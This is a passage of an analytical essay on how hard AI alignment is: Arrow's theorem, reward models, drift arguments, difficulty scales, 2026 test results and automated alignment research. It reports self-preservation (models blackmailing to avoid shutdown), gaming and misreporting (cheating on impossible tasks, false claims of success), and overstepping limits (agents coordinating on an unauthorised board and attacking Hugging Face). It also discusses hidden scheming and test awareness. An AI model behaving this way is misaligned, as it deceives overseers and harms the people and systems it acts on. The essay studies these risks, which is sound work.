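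Großmann warns that unless people define "intention" in advance, they can call any bad result "unintended" and blame misalignment. Suppose an AI system had invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2000. The system would have been aligned by the standards of the time, but if transformers later caused severe harm, anyone judging by outcomes would have to say it had been misaligned all along. Großmann proposes fixing the target beforehand, much as courts judge negligence by what a person could have known. This seems right, so his first point counts more against careless definitions than against alignment. Disagreement among people about what they want is a harder problem.

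### A vote with no winner

Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe have to decide what an AI assistant should do when a user asks for help with a dangerous hobby. It could help, help but add a warning, or refuse.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Help | Warn | Refuse |
| Ben | Warn | Refuse | Help |
| Chloe | Refuse | Help | Warn |

Chloe would like the assistant to refuse, but if it does help, she would rather it didn't lecture. Each person's ranking makes sense. Yet Ana and Chloe prefer helping to warning, Ana and Ben prefer warning to refusing, and Ben and Chloe prefer refusing to helping. These preferences form a Condorcet cycle, so whichever option the developer chooses, two of the three people would prefer the same alternative.

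Cycles matter for AI because of a common training method, reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of answers, and developers use the comparisons to build a reward model that scores each answer. They then train the language model to produce high-scoring answers. But these scores cannot represent a cycle. If helping scores higher than warning, and warning higher than refusing, then helping must score higher than refusing.

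Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) prove in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* that a reward model can represent a group's majority preferences if and only if those preferences contain no cycle, such as majorities preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. If three people rank three options at random, the chance of a cycle is about 6% (12 of the 216 possible combinations of rankings). Liu and colleagues show that under a more general random model, a cycle becomes almost certain as the number of possible answers grows, and a language model can give an enormous number of answers.

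A cycle among three terrible answers wouldn't matter much, since the system shouldn't give any of them. But Liu and colleagues also show that the chance that some answer beats every other by majority vote falls towards zero. Both results assume that people's rankings are independent random draws. Real people agree about a lot, for example that a correct answer is better than a false one, so we can't infer from the theorems how often cycles occur in practice.

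### What Arrow's theorem does and doesn't show

Majority voting is not the only rule with problems. In 1950 the economist Kenneth Arrow considered every rule that turns any combination of individual rankings of three or more options into a single group ranking without cycles. He proved that no such rule can meet all of these conditions:

- If everybody prefers X to Y, the group ranking puts X above Y.
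- The group's order of X and Y depends only on how each person orders X and Y, and not on what they think of other options.
- No single person's preferences always decide the group's.

Standard reward learning breaks the second condition. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) shows that, with unlimited data and a separate score for each answer, this method ranks answers in the same order as the Borda count. With three options, this voting rule gives an option two points for each first place and one for each second place.

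Suppose three people rank the options help, warn, refuse, and two people rank them warn, refuse, help. If each person's ranking gives an option one point for every option below it, warning gets 7 points, helping gets 6 and refusing gets 2. Warning wins, although three of the five people prefer helping. If we remove refusing, which all five rank below warning, helping beats warning by 3 points to 2. Similarly, adding many paraphrases of one answer to the training comparisons can change the scores of the others.

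In practice, reward models can't give every answer its own separate score, because they have to generalise to answers that nobody has rated. Halpern and colleagues report that some reward models of this kind even break Arrow's first condition, scoring an answer below one that every judge considered worse. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) describes how researchers have already adapted a voting rule to restore the lost guarantees. So this failure is a flaw in particular methods, whereas Arrow's theorem applies to every rule of the kind he considered.

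Arrow's theorem shows that no rule for combining everybody's preferences into a single ranking can meet all of his fairness conditions for every possible set of preferences. It doesn't show that an AI system serving many people must treat them badly. Parliaments and committees are subject to the same theorem and still make decisions that most people accept.

An AI system does not have to rank its answers either. Nash learning from human feedback trains a model to choose among answers with certain probabilities, so that people would not, on average, prefer any alternative to its choices. For Ana, Ben and Chloe, the model would give each answer a third of the time. A lottery like this is reasonable for a question of opinion but a poor way to make an irreversible decision. Developers could also collect more information, since Arrow's rules use only the order of people's preferences, not their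 strength. According to Halpern and colleagues, asking each person for two comparisons instead of one can, under mild conditions, reveal enough about the population to optimise for any chosen measure of its welfare.

A developer can also choose a narrower target and have the system follow the instructions of one person or organisation, which leaves only one set of preferences to satisfy. That person or organisation is then a dictator in Arrow's sense, so it matters a great deal who gives the instructions and what limits apply to them.

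Avoiding catastrophe requires still less agreement. Almost nobody wants human extinction, and Arrow's theorem allows voting rules, such as the Borda count, that always rank one outcome above another when everybody prefers it. People will still disagree about how much risk to accept in return for faster medical progress, but they don't have to settle their disagreements about abortion or taxation first.

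For questions that people have to settle together, the philosophers Iason Gabriel and Geoff Keeling propose aligning AI with principles chosen through a fair process. Großmann finds this more plausible than assuming one correct set of values, but objects that it moves the problem to defining a fair process. That is true, but defining a fair process is probably an easier problem, because people who disagree bitterly about policy often accept the result of the same election. It is also mostly a political problem, and more technical alignment research would do little to solve it.

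### Values that change with use

People's values also change over time. Großmann notes that many views on gender, sexuality and acceptable speech that were common a few decades ago are no longer acceptable. AI systems may themselves cause such changes. He uses the term "performative target shift" for when a system's actions alter the values by which people later judge it.

Suppose users rate a news assistant every day, and it makes them slightly more partisan. They start to prefer partisan answers, and its ratings go up. The assistant is now better than ever by its users' present values, but it has done something they would have objected to a year ago.

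AI systems can change the values of the people who judge them, and we can't avoid this problem by choosing which date's values to use. Always using people's earlier values would preserve old prejudices, while always using their later values would reward the systems for manipulation. But teachers and newspapers also change the values of the people who judge them, and we don't conclude that good teaching is impossible. We try to distinguish persuasion from manipulation, mostly case by case and not very reliably.

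Developers can keep correcting a system after they release it, as OpenAI did when it withdrew the flattering version of GPT-4o. This works if people notice a change and dislike it, but not if the system has changed what they dislike or they have lost the power to correct it. A system that leaves people informed and able to change it may therefore be a better target than one that perfectly matches their values at release.

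### One failure in a million uses

Großmann also argues that nearly perfect alignment may not be enough. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a system fails once in every million uses and people use it ten million times a day:

10,000,000 uses per day × 1 failure per 1,000,000 uses = 10 expected failures per day

This is an excellent record if each failure is a bad recipe. But if one failure in 10,000 is catastrophic, a system that fails 3,650 times a year will cause an expected 0.365 catastrophes a year. If catastrophes happen independently, the chance of at least one in the first year is about 31%. If only one failure in ten million is catastrophic, that chance is about 0.04%.

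Failures can also cause more failures. If each one causes 0.5 more on average, the day's ten failures lead to 10 + 5 + 2.5 + ..., or 20 in total. If each causes 0.9 more, the total is 100. If each causes one or more, the expected number keeps growing until something else stops it. Großmann mentions that AI systems might copy themselves, and cites a 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face. The research organisation METR found that the agents recognised the attack was unintended but continued anyway. One gave the reason "peers doing it. We should continue".

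Copies of a model share the same flaws, so they may fail at the same time. At ten million uses a day, an average of one failure per million uses could mean ten scattered failures every day, or none for most of a year and then 3,650 in an hour, when some event triggers a flaw that every copy has. The damage from scattered failures is much easier to repair.

This argument greatly raises the required standard, but it doesn't show that the standard can't be met. A system used ten million times a day would be used 36.5 billion times in ten years. To keep the chance of a catastrophe over that period below 1%, the system would have to cause a catastrophe less than once in about 3.7 trillion uses. Nobody could establish such a low rate by testing alone. Developers would need designs that rule out whole classes of catastrophe, or barriers that stop a single failure from becoming a catastrophe.

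### When aligned agents do harm together

Großmann's third claim is that alignment "does not compose", meaning that individually aligned systems may not be aligned as a group. This can happen even if every system does exactly what its owner wants.

Suppose each of ten fishing firms has an AI agent that perfectly follows its instruction to maximise the firm's profit. Catching one more tonne of fish earns a firm £100 but reduces the value of future catches by £200, a loss that the ten firms share equally. An agent that catches the extra tonne therefore makes its owner £80 better off. But if all ten agents do so, each owner gains £100 and loses £200, ending up £100 worse off. Better alignment with each owner wouldn't help, because every agent already does what its owner asked. The firms need a quota, which their agents could perhaps help them negotiate.

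Großmann also cites experiments. Judy Hanwen Shen and colleagues built organisations of several agents from models trained to follow the written principles that Anthropic gives its Claude models. These organisations met business goals more effectively than single agents, but their solutions followed the ethical principles less closely. In another experiment, letting agents with a shared goal talk privately led some of them to pursue conflicting goals and made the group perform worse. However, agents that discussed colluding didn't always collude.

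Großmann acknowledges that these experiments use different notions of alignment and that none shows the individual agents were perfectly aligned. The harm could therefore come from flaws in individual agents that appear only when the agents interact. If so, that is a reason to do more alignment research, including research on groups of agents. The fishing example supports his claim better, because the agents in it have no flaws.

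### Machines that drift

Ellen makes a more radical argument, granting that people might build an aligned superintelligence but concluding that the machines would kill everybody anyway. He calls the argument substrate-needs convergence (a substrate is the material that something is made of). It concerns machines that no longer need people because they mine their own materials and build their own replacement parts. *Substrate Needs Convergence*, an introduction to the theory, claims that no self-sufficient system of this kind can, even in principle, be compatible with biological life.

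*What if Alignment is Not Enough?*, a summary that Ellen helped to edit, gives eight premises, which in simpler words are:

1. No system can fully sense, predict and control its surroundings.
2. Machinery that repairs, upgrades or copies itself will have effects that even a superintelligence can't foresee.
3. Because of these effects, some parts of the system will come to favour growth more than the system intended.
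4. Natural selection favours those parts over parts that serve the original goals.
5. Holding this process back takes more control than any system could have.
6. Parts that best serve their own needs gradually replace the rest.
7. The physical needs of machines are incompatible with those of biological life.
8. Self-sustaining machines have a competitive advantage over biological life.

The machines therefore expand until they have destroyed all biological life, whatever goals they started with. In *The convergent dynamic we missed*, Ellen illustrates the seventh premise with temperature. Making chips takes heat above 1,400 °C and computers run best in extreme cold, but people need roughly room temperature throughout their lives. He repeats an estimate by his mentor, Forrest Landry, that this expansion would take less than 500 years.

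Premises 1 and 2 are hard to dispute. Premise 7 is less convincing, because people already live near very hot furnaces. The two sets of needs conflict fatally only if the machines keep expanding. The summary's reply is that people have a reason to stop damaging the living world, because they depend on it, and machines would not. But an aligned system's goals would give it another reason to stop, and it would lose that reason only if it could not preserve those goals, so the argument depends on premise 5.

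Ellen agrees that premise 5 is the main crux. The summary aims only to make the argument plausible and doesn't try to prove the premise. When a reader asked for a link to the proof, Ellen replied that there was no point in moving to the formal reasoning until people understood the overall shape of the argument.

Premise 5 is much stronger than the claim that control is always imperfect. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the drifting parts of a system grow by 10% a month. If a control process then removes 10% of them each month, their number slowly falls, because 1.1 × 0.9 = 0.99. The process can miss some errors and still work, as long as it removes errors faster than they spread. *Lenses of control*, a follow-up to the summary, argues that unintended consequences are inevitable and allow evolution to act. That may be true, but premise 5 also requires that evolution always work faster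 than correction.

Ellen's best argument for this is that a system can correct only the errors it detects, so the errors that survive and spread will be the ones it misses. Bacteria become resistant to antibiotics in a similar way. But software has a defence that bacteria lack. One commenter suggested that many copies of an AI system could repeatedly compare their entire software and shut down any copy that differs. This would catch a change even if nobody could tell it was harmful.

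Ellen replies that such methods can correct a flipped bit, but not higher-level errors, such as the combined effects of many automated factories. In the discussion under *What if alignment is not enough*, he adds that backups work well in aeronautics because the code there doesn't constantly change. He is right that comparing a system with its original copy won't work if the system has to keep learning. But the system could learn more slowly, test changes before copying them, or regularly restart from a trusted version. Factories and hardware are harder to reset than software, and I don't think anybody has shown how well such methods would work on them.

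Another defender of the argument cites a Boeing aircraft that lost a door in flight, even though two earlier crashes had led to tighter controls. The example shows that small errors can combine and get past careful people, but not that they must accumulate until the whole system fails.

An aligned superintelligence might also foresee the drift and prevent it, perhaps by keeping its factories on other planets or by shutting itself down. Ellen objects that this assumes the conclusion. I think he is wrong, because his argument already grants that the system is aligned at first, and the system would need to stay aligned only long enough to act. Another defender suggests that alignment might last only a moment, or that the system might have other goals it would rather pursue. But then the problem would mainly be poor alignment at the start rather than slow selection among components.

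### Impossible, or not enough

Arrow's theorem proves that one ideal way of combining preferences is impossible, but people can build an aligned system without combining preferences that way. If Ellen's argument were sound, machines that maintain themselves without people could not stay aligned indefinitely. That would be a strong reason never to build such machines, but it wouldn't rule out aligned systems that depend on human industry. Because the argument is unproved, it should lower a funder's confidence in indefinite alignment somewhat and barely change her confidence that an aligned system can be built at all.

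Großmann's arguments about changing values and rare failures imply that alignment is a harder target and needs continued work. His argument about groups shows only that alignment is not enough, which affects how much a solution is worth. As an invented example, a funder who once thought solving alignment would remove all the expected harm from AI might now think it would remove 70%. Each percentage point that her grants add to the chance of a solution would then be worth 30% less to her. Großmann would put resources into making institutions more resilient, but this drop justifies moving her money only if it would now do more good there.

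## Estimating how hard alignment is from the behaviour of current systems

The proofs and arguments so far give little reason to think that an aligned system can't exist, but they don't show how much work it would take to build one. A funder has to estimate that from how current AI systems behave and what happens when developers try to improve them.

The behaviour of current systems supports a spread of credences over how hard alignment might be, not a single figure. A reader can divide the possible levels of difficulty into groups, give each group a credence, and revise the credences as evidence arrives. An observation favours a group only if it was more likely under that group than under the others, so the reader first needs to know what each group predicts.

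### Ten levels in three groups

In 2023 Chris Olah of Anthropic described alignment difficulty as a range from very easy to impossible. *Ten Levels of AI Alignment Difficulty* (2023) turned this range into a numbered scale. It defines each level by the technique that would suffice to align AI systems powerful enough to transform society, and later techniques build on earlier ones.

At level 1, systems do the common-sense version of what people ask without special effort from developers. At level 2, careful human feedback is enough, and at level 3 developers add feedback from AI systems that apply written principles. At level 4, people can't judge a system's work alone, so AI systems help them, which researchers call scalable oversight. At level 5, AI systems also research better ways to judge it. Level 6 adds interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. At level 7, models evade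 even that, but researchers can still contain them and learn from dangerous experiments. At level 8, experiments come too late or are too risky, so people need a theory before they build the system. At level 9, developers must abandon deep learning, the method behind nearly all current AI, and at level 10 alignment is impossible in principle.

| Group | Levels | What we would expect to see |
|---|---|---|
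| Easy | 1–3 | Failures are crude and visible. Patches fix them, and the same kinds of patch keep working on stronger models. |
| Hard | 4–7 | Models behave well where somebody can check and worse where nobody can. At the higher levels they hide their aims or resist training. |
| Out of reach | 8–10 | Methods that worked on weaker models suddenly fail on stronger ones. |

"Out of reach" here means that trial and error can't solve alignment. People might still solve it by other means at level 8 or 9, and the impossibility arguments apply only to level 10.

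A follow-up, *How difficult is AI Alignment?* (2024), describes a real failure at the easy levels, in which an AI system meant to do research by itself tried to get round its limits on computing time and download unauthorised software. It did not hide this, and people noticed. The follow-up's example for level 4 or 5 is a hypothetical assistant that answers truthfully until someone asks about an economic policy too complex for human experts to analyse. It then gives the answer its overseers would like, because nobody can immediately tell that it is wrong. A level 6 system would avoid even that lie, because people would eventually discover it. It would behave perfectly for years while it waited for a chance to pursue some other aim.

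A patient level 6 system, one of the worst cases, therefore looks the same in behavioural tests as a level 1 system, the best case. A long record of good behaviour can rule out many kinds of clumsy misalignment, but it can't by itself distinguish these two.

The scale also has limits as a planning tool. Its levels are ordered but not evenly spaced, and its author suspects there are big jumps between levels 5 and 6 and between levels 7 and 8. Even the order is uncertain, because interpretability might prove easier than scalable oversight. Since the levels don't measure effort, a funder who wants to estimate the range of effort alignment might take has to add her own guess about how much each technique would require. The required level may also rise as models improve. In 2023 the scale's author thought GPT-4 needed techniques between levels 2 and 3, about the level of those already in use,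 but that its successor might need level 5.

### The case for alignment by default

In 2019, prominent AI researchers were still debating whether an AI system could be made to understand human values. The leading method then was trial and error in simulated worlds. AlphaGo Zero, for example, learned the board game Go from millions of games against itself, and nothing in those games could have taught it about honesty or harm. Language models start by learning to predict vast amounts of human writing, which contains many examples of both. Garriga-Alonso told the publication Transformer that the result "understands human values fairly innately". If so, developers only have to get the model to act on a concept of harm it already has, rather than build that concept from nothing.

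The next step is to argue that such training carries over to new situations. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine*, a reply to a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, cites experiments in which models trained to follow instructions in a narrow area, such as answering questions in English, also followed instructions about programming and instructions in other languages. The essay calls it "at least plausible" that instruction-following would carry over even to a system with the power to overthrow governments.

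Yudkowsky and Soares compare AI training to evolution, which shaped people to have children but produced people who use contraception. The essay replies that most people still want children, and usually their own, so evolution's aim survived a huge change of circumstances fairly well. This reply is only half convincing, because birth rates have fallen below replacement in much of the world, and a superintelligence whose aims were mostly as intended could still do a lot of damage where they differed.

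The best evidence for optimism comes from developers' attempts to fix misbehaviour in their models. In early 2025, Leike was nervous enough about misbehaviour in the new reasoning models to write an internal memo about it at Anthropic. Claude 3.7 Sonnet often cheated on programming tests, OpenAI's o3 often made false statements, and in experiments most of these models would blackmail people to avoid being shut down. By January 2026, when he wrote *Alignment is not solved*, he thought the memo had aged badly.

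Leike relies mainly on automated auditing, in which one AI system puts the model being tested into tempting situations, such as an imminent shutdown that it can prevent only by harming people, and another scores the model's behaviour. By this measure, Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, was much more aligned than the models Anthropic had released in May, and Opus 4.5 did better still in November. Blackmail and similar behaviour fell to "essentially 0" after Anthropic added some training examples and reward data aimed at it.

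Leike's team checked whether the models scored well merely because they had learned to recognise tests. They examined the internals of Opus 4.5 and found a set of training data that made it much more likely to notice when it was in a test. They removed the data, and the final model was both less aware of tests and less misaligned. If test awareness had been responsible for most of the good scores, we would expect those scores to get worse. Other parts of the training may have changed too, so this isn't a clean experiment, and Leike doesn't claim that the result holds for other companies' models.

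Optimists also expect many chances to correct mistakes. Garriga-Alonso argues that no new model will gain a decisive advantage over everybody else, because models are expensive and have improved smoothly, so people can fail at alignment repeatedly and learn each time. The blogger Nicholas Decker, in *AI Alignment is the Default*, compares this to aviation, where nobody has a grand theory of why aircraft crash. When engineers found metal fatigue in engines, regulators required inspections, and everyone moved on to the next problem. Decker sees no categorical difference between training a model to write code that solves a problem and training it not to kill everyone.

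One of his readers replied that developers can check a model's code by running it, but when they train the model to behave well, they can't tell from its answers whether they have changed its goals or only taught it what they expect to see. The aviation record also comes from failures that people could see and survive.

### The case that the hard part has not started

Hubinger (2025), in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, accepts most of the facts that optimists cite. He leads a team at Anthropic that looks for weaknesses in the company's alignment work, and he thinks most current language models are "pretty well aligned". He would probably choose the values Claude 3 Opus would reach on full reflection over those a median human would reach. But he gives substantial probability to alignment being as hard as the Apollo programme, far harder than building a steam engine on Olah's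 range, and he thinks the last few years have produced little evidence against this.

His reason is that people can still check what these models do. If someone can see the fault in a transcript, developers can correct the model and check again. With a system much smarter than its overseers, the fault may be too subtle to notice, and then developers can't reliably correct it. A commenter on the essay that defends optimism recalls an early experiment in which human judges rewarded a simulated robot hand for grasping a ball. The hand learned to look as if it were holding the ball, which was easier, and the judges couldn't tell. The commenter worries that people will one day judge alignment plans in the same way.

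Leike largely agrees. He writes that aligning superhuman models would feel like improving a score on a test you can't look at and don't fully trust. His team spent much of 2025 on hard tasks without clear right answers and made little progress. He and Hubinger differ mainly on how easily people can get help from AI systems before they face the problem.

Good oversight may also fail to produce a model that behaves well for the right reasons. In early 2024 Hubinger gave three ways in which this could go wrong, with a probability that each would be catastrophic:

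| Source of misalignment | Chance of catastrophe, early 2024 | Hubinger's view in late 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Learning to predict text is enough to produce it | 5–10% | Cut to 1–5% |
| Later training brings out a misaligned character | 10–15% | It has happened, but only in forms that are easy to detect |
| Training on long real-world projects produces agents that seek power | 20–25% | Still the most worrying, and barely encountered |

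The second row depends on how models imitate characters. A weak model can act out a villainous AI from fiction, and Hubinger thinks the blackmail experiments brought out something like that, but it can't convincingly imitate a real superintelligence. As models improve, training will favour characters that use more of the model's ability, and if one of those is misaligned, it should be much better at hiding its misalignment.

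The third row covers an older argument. Suppose developers train a system to run a company profitably for years. Money, influence and survival help with that, so training rewards the system for pursuing them. A system with its own long-term goals would also have a reason to act aligned during training, so that nobody changes those goals. A system that does this scores well whatever its goals are, so training no longer corrects them. Hubinger says companies have done little training of this kind so far but are moving towards it.

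If the three risks are independent and his other two estimates still stand, neither of which he claims, the chance of at least one catastrophe was about 32–43% in early 2024. His lower estimate of the first risk reduces that to about 29–39%. Two years of reassuring evidence about text prediction lowered the total by only a few percentage points because he had never thought that most of the danger came from text prediction.

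A fair objection to this argument is that if every success shows the problem was easy, no success can ever count against the pessimists. But some earlier pessimists did make a testable prediction, that highly capable AI would pursue goals ruthlessly. Language models have become very capable while behaving more like a crowd of different people. This should lower our confidence in the bleakest theories. It is weaker evidence about systems that companies train for years-long projects, where those theories give a specific reason to expect ruthlessness.

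Greenblatt told Transformer that the basic methods of scalable oversight had worked better than he expected, but he still thinks that "lots of stuff starts breaking down" once models are far beyond human ability. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, expects trouble especially as systems go from less powerful than humans to more powerful, because they will suddenly have many more ways to act and to hide what they do. Both therefore expect the informative evidence to come from systems that don't exist yet.

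### What the systems of 2026 did

Several companies now give models programming tasks that nobody can complete honestly, and count how often the models cheat or falsely report success. *I read all 232 pages of the Opus 4.7 system card*, a summary of Anthropic's test results for that model, gives these rates of attempted cheating:

| Model | By default | With an instruction not to cheat |
|---|---|---|
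| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45% | 25% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 45% | 37.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40% | 27.5% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 37.5% | 20% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 45% | 12.5% |

All the figures are multiples of 2.5%, as they would be if each model had made 40 attempts. If so, the gaps of a few points could easily be chance, but the fall from 45% to 12.5% for Opus 4.7 is probably real. Optimists can point out that asking the model not to cheat prevented most of the cheating. The default column favours the pessimists, since it shows no improvement across three successive Opus models, including Opus 4.5, which did so well in Leike's audits.

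OpenAI's record is less steady. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, gave GPT-5.5 an impossible programming task. According to OpenAI's system card (the document of test results that accompanies a release), the model falsely claimed success in 29% of samples, compared with 7% for GPT-5.4 and 10% for GPT-5.3 Codex. Comparing 29% with 45% is not a sound way to rank the companies, because the first figure measures false reports and the second measures attempts to cheat.

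GPT-5.5 showed no deceptive actions on Apollo's other tests of covert behaviour, and Apollo found no sign of a substantially higher risk of catastrophe than with earlier models. But good results are slightly weaker evidence of alignment with each release, because the models more often clearly mention that they might be in an alignment test. GPT-5.5 did so in 22.1% of samples, compared with 17.3% and 11.7% for early versions of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.3 Codex.

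Researchers caught these false reports easily because they knew the tasks were impossible. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) argues that such behaviour seems to get worse on harder tasks, and will be harder to catch when people don't know the right answer themselves. OpenAI reported in its system card for the next model, GPT-5.6, that the model had a greater tendency than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what the user intended in programming tasks.

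The most serious incident of the year came in July, when OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity test attacked Hugging Face. In its August investigation, METR reported that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from each other, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought they were mainly trying to learn how the test's scoring worked, rather than to steal the answers.

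This incident partly fits the easy levels of the scale and partly the hard ones. The agents left a record that investigators could read, and chasing a score is the sort of crude failure expected at the easy levels. But they also coordinated through a channel that their overseers didn't know about, which is closer to what would be expected at the hard levels. An incident can also happen because a company applied a sufficient technique carelessly. At level 2, human feedback works if developers use it diligently, so a containment failure during a rushed test is only weak evidence that feedback isn't enough. It is stronger evidence about whether companies will use the methods they have.

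In September Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI knew about the misbehaviour and had a strong commercial reason to fix it, but had not done so in time for the planned release. This is some evidence against the idea that simple patches always work, although a few more months of ordinary training might still be enough. OpenAI did detect the problem before release, so it isn't an example of the undetectable failures that worry Hubinger most.

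### What a rating of "low" is evidence of

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published on 22 September, says that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment is "low". In *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), Anthropic adds that the model has the best scores so far on its automated audit, and that its alignment testing as a whole now also covers impossible tasks and situations modelled on real incidents.

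In July, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 described the alignment risk from another model, Claude Fable 5, as "very low". The rating had risen to "low" in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, dated 1 September. Between the two, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests, as Anadolu Agency reported. Anthropic deserves credit for changing the rating in response to bad news, but readers can't tell from words like "low" how much its estimate of the risk rose.

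A model's risk rating depends on what the model could do as well as on how often it misbehaves. A summary by hugobowne, *Section 4a*, quotes Anthropic's assessment that Claude Mythos Preview was its best-aligned model to date "by a significant margin" but also probably posed the greatest alignment-related risk of any Anthropic model to date. The model misbehaved less often but could do more harm when it did, so a funder should not read the risk rating as a measure of how hard alignment is.

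Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) gives the reasoning behind "low". It is a safety assessment, an overall judgement from many pieces of evidence of how likely a system is to be safe. Its main claims are that the models are unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly, that the misalignment Anthropic knows about would do little harm, and that severe misalignment it doesn't know about is very unlikely. Anthropic bases the last claim partly on its experience with earlier models. This is reasonable for a model slightly stronger than the last one, but it assumes that earlier models are a good guide to later ones, and optimists and pessimists disagree about whether that holds for superintelligence. Anthropic acknowledges that abilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale, and that models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

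Outside checks are still limited. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed Anthropic's argument on METR's behalf in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They describe their review as relatively lightweight and worked only from the report. Anthropic could veto or redact the review, though it redacted nothing. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* finds places where Anthropic's reassurance about that earlier model goes further than its evidence, but doesn't claim that the model was unsafe. When Anthropic again rated misalignment risk as low for Claude Mythos 5.2 in November, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz tentatively agreed, while also describing such ratings as ultimately "a function of vibes" in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*.

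### One update, worked through

As an example with invented numbers, suppose a funder starts with a 30% credence that alignment is easy, 50% that it is hard and 20% that it is out of reach. She then learns that developers have trained away another misbehaviour, such as blackmail, in a model whose work people can check. She puts the chance of seeing this at 90% if alignment is easy, 80% if it is hard and 70% if it is out of reach. The last two figures are high because developers work on whatever faults they can see, so she would probably have seen this result even if alignment were not easy.

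To update, she multiplies each credence by the chance of the observation, then divides each of the three products by their total, 0.81, so that the new credences add up to 100%.

| | Easy | Hard | Out of reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credence before | 30% | 50% | 20% |
| Chance of the observation | 90% | 80% | 70% |
| Product | 0.27 | 0.40 | 0.14 |
| Credence after | 33.3% | 49.4% | 17.3% |

Her credence in "easy" rises by about three points. Next she reads that a new model cheats on 45% of impossible tasks. She judges that such a result had a 40% chance if alignment is easy and a 50% chance in each of the other cases. Her credences become 28.6%, 52.9% and 18.5%, nearly the same as before she read either finding. The two findings would be reported very differently, but they changed her credences little because neither was much more likely in one case than in another.

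This also explains why people can follow the same news for years without agreeing. An optimist who starts with an 80% probability that alignment is "easy" would move to 82% on hearing about the blackmail fix, and a pessimist who starts at 5% would move to 6%.

Such fixes aren't independent evidence. They probably all worked for the same reason, which is that people could see what was wrong, so after the first few our funder should hardly change her credences. If she saw ten and treated them as independent, her credence in "easy" would rise from 30% to 64%, and her credence in "out of reach" would fall to 3%. Bowkis and colleagues identify this as a general danger in safety assessments. The individual results can all be correct and the overall conclusion still badly overconfident, because the results share assumptions and methods.

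The starting credences need arguments too. According to the essay defending optimism, AI systems might learn to scheme or might learn to follow instructions, and it is unclear why anyone should be confident of either. One commenter replied with an analogy to the last digit of 139!, the product of all whole numbers from 1 to 139. That digit must be 0 because 10 is one of the numbers multiplied, but someone who hadn't noticed this might give each digit a 10% chance. The commenter thinks Yudkowsky has a roughly equally strong argument that alignment is hard. A funder who agrees should not spread their starting credences anything like evenly. But many researchers who know Yudkowsky's argument well remain unconvinced, unlike readers of the two-line argument about 139!, who all accept it.

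Some observations would change her estimate a lot. Suppose researchers discovered, only by studying a leading model's internal processes, that it had passed every behavioural test while pursuing a hidden long-term aim. She might give this discovery a 1% chance if alignment is easy, 20% if it is hard and 25% if it is out of reach. Starting again from 30%, her credence that alignment is easy would fall to 2%.

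Equally strong evidence that alignment is easy is harder to get. Suppose examiners who secretly held the answers confirmed that a model did honest work on problems too hard for its overseers. She might give this result an 80% chance if alignment is easy. But a patient, deceptive model would also pass, so the chance can't be very low in the other cases. If she put it at 40% in each of them, her credence in "easy" would rise from 30% to 46%.

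Researchers could eventually measure, rather than guess, how often a misaligned model appears aligned. Hubinger wants them to build more "model organisms", which are models deliberately made misaligned for study. Because the researchers know what they planted, they can count how often the usual tests miss it and how often the usual training removes it. If ordinary training makes such models look aligned 80% of the time while the planted aim survives, then the next apparently successful fix in a real model should barely change anyone's estimate of how hard alignment is.

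## Judging whether AI systems will do the alignment research themselves

Even if alignment needs more research than people could finish in time, AI systems might do much of it. On this view, humans have to align only the first AI system that can do alignment research as well as the best human experts. That system works out how to align a slightly more capable successor, which does the same for the next system, and so on up to superintelligence. A funder could then believe that aligning a superintelligence is extremely hard and still expect humans to succeed at their part.

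This plan for automated alignment research requires trust at every step. Bowkis and colleagues, of the UK's AI Security Institute, describe it as a series of numbered agents. Agent N and its human colleagues develop alignment methods for Agent N+1. They then write a safety assessment, which estimates how likely it is that Agent N+1 is not scheming, or strategically pursuing a hidden objective. If the estimate is high enough, developers deploy Agent N+1, and it helps to assess Agent N+2. People have to establish for themselves that the first agent, Agent 0, isn't scheming.

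Even if the plan works, developers have to train the research agents, check their work, and give them computing power that could otherwise go towards building stronger models.

### From OpenAI's plan to Anthropic's experiments

OpenAI announced a version of the plan in August 2022. It would train AI systems with human feedback, train them to help people evaluate other systems, and eventually train them to do alignment research. In July 2023 it formed a team, led by Leike and OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, to build an automated alignment researcher of roughly human ability. OpenAI promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, and aimed to solve the main technical problems within four years. It disbanded the team in May 2024, after both leaders had left.

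Anthropic's recent statements are more tentative. In August 2026 it wrote that once Claude is better at alignment research than the best humans, "we might want Claude to directly align its stronger successors". OpenAI has publicised AI's help with training models in general. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI advertised in July that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped to train a smaller model and saved researchers several weeks, but that the 81-page system card doesn't mention this.

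### Why small steps might be enough

Carlsmith used to judge the difficulty of alignment by asking whether humans could work out on their own how to align a superintelligence. He now thinks that was the wrong question, and that the right one is whether people can safely build AI systems that do alignment research at the level of top experts. This can't be harder than building an aligned superintelligence, which would itself be such a system, and he thinks it is probably much easier. People would also have a better chance of checking the work of a system that isn't superintelligent, and of containing it if something goes wrong.

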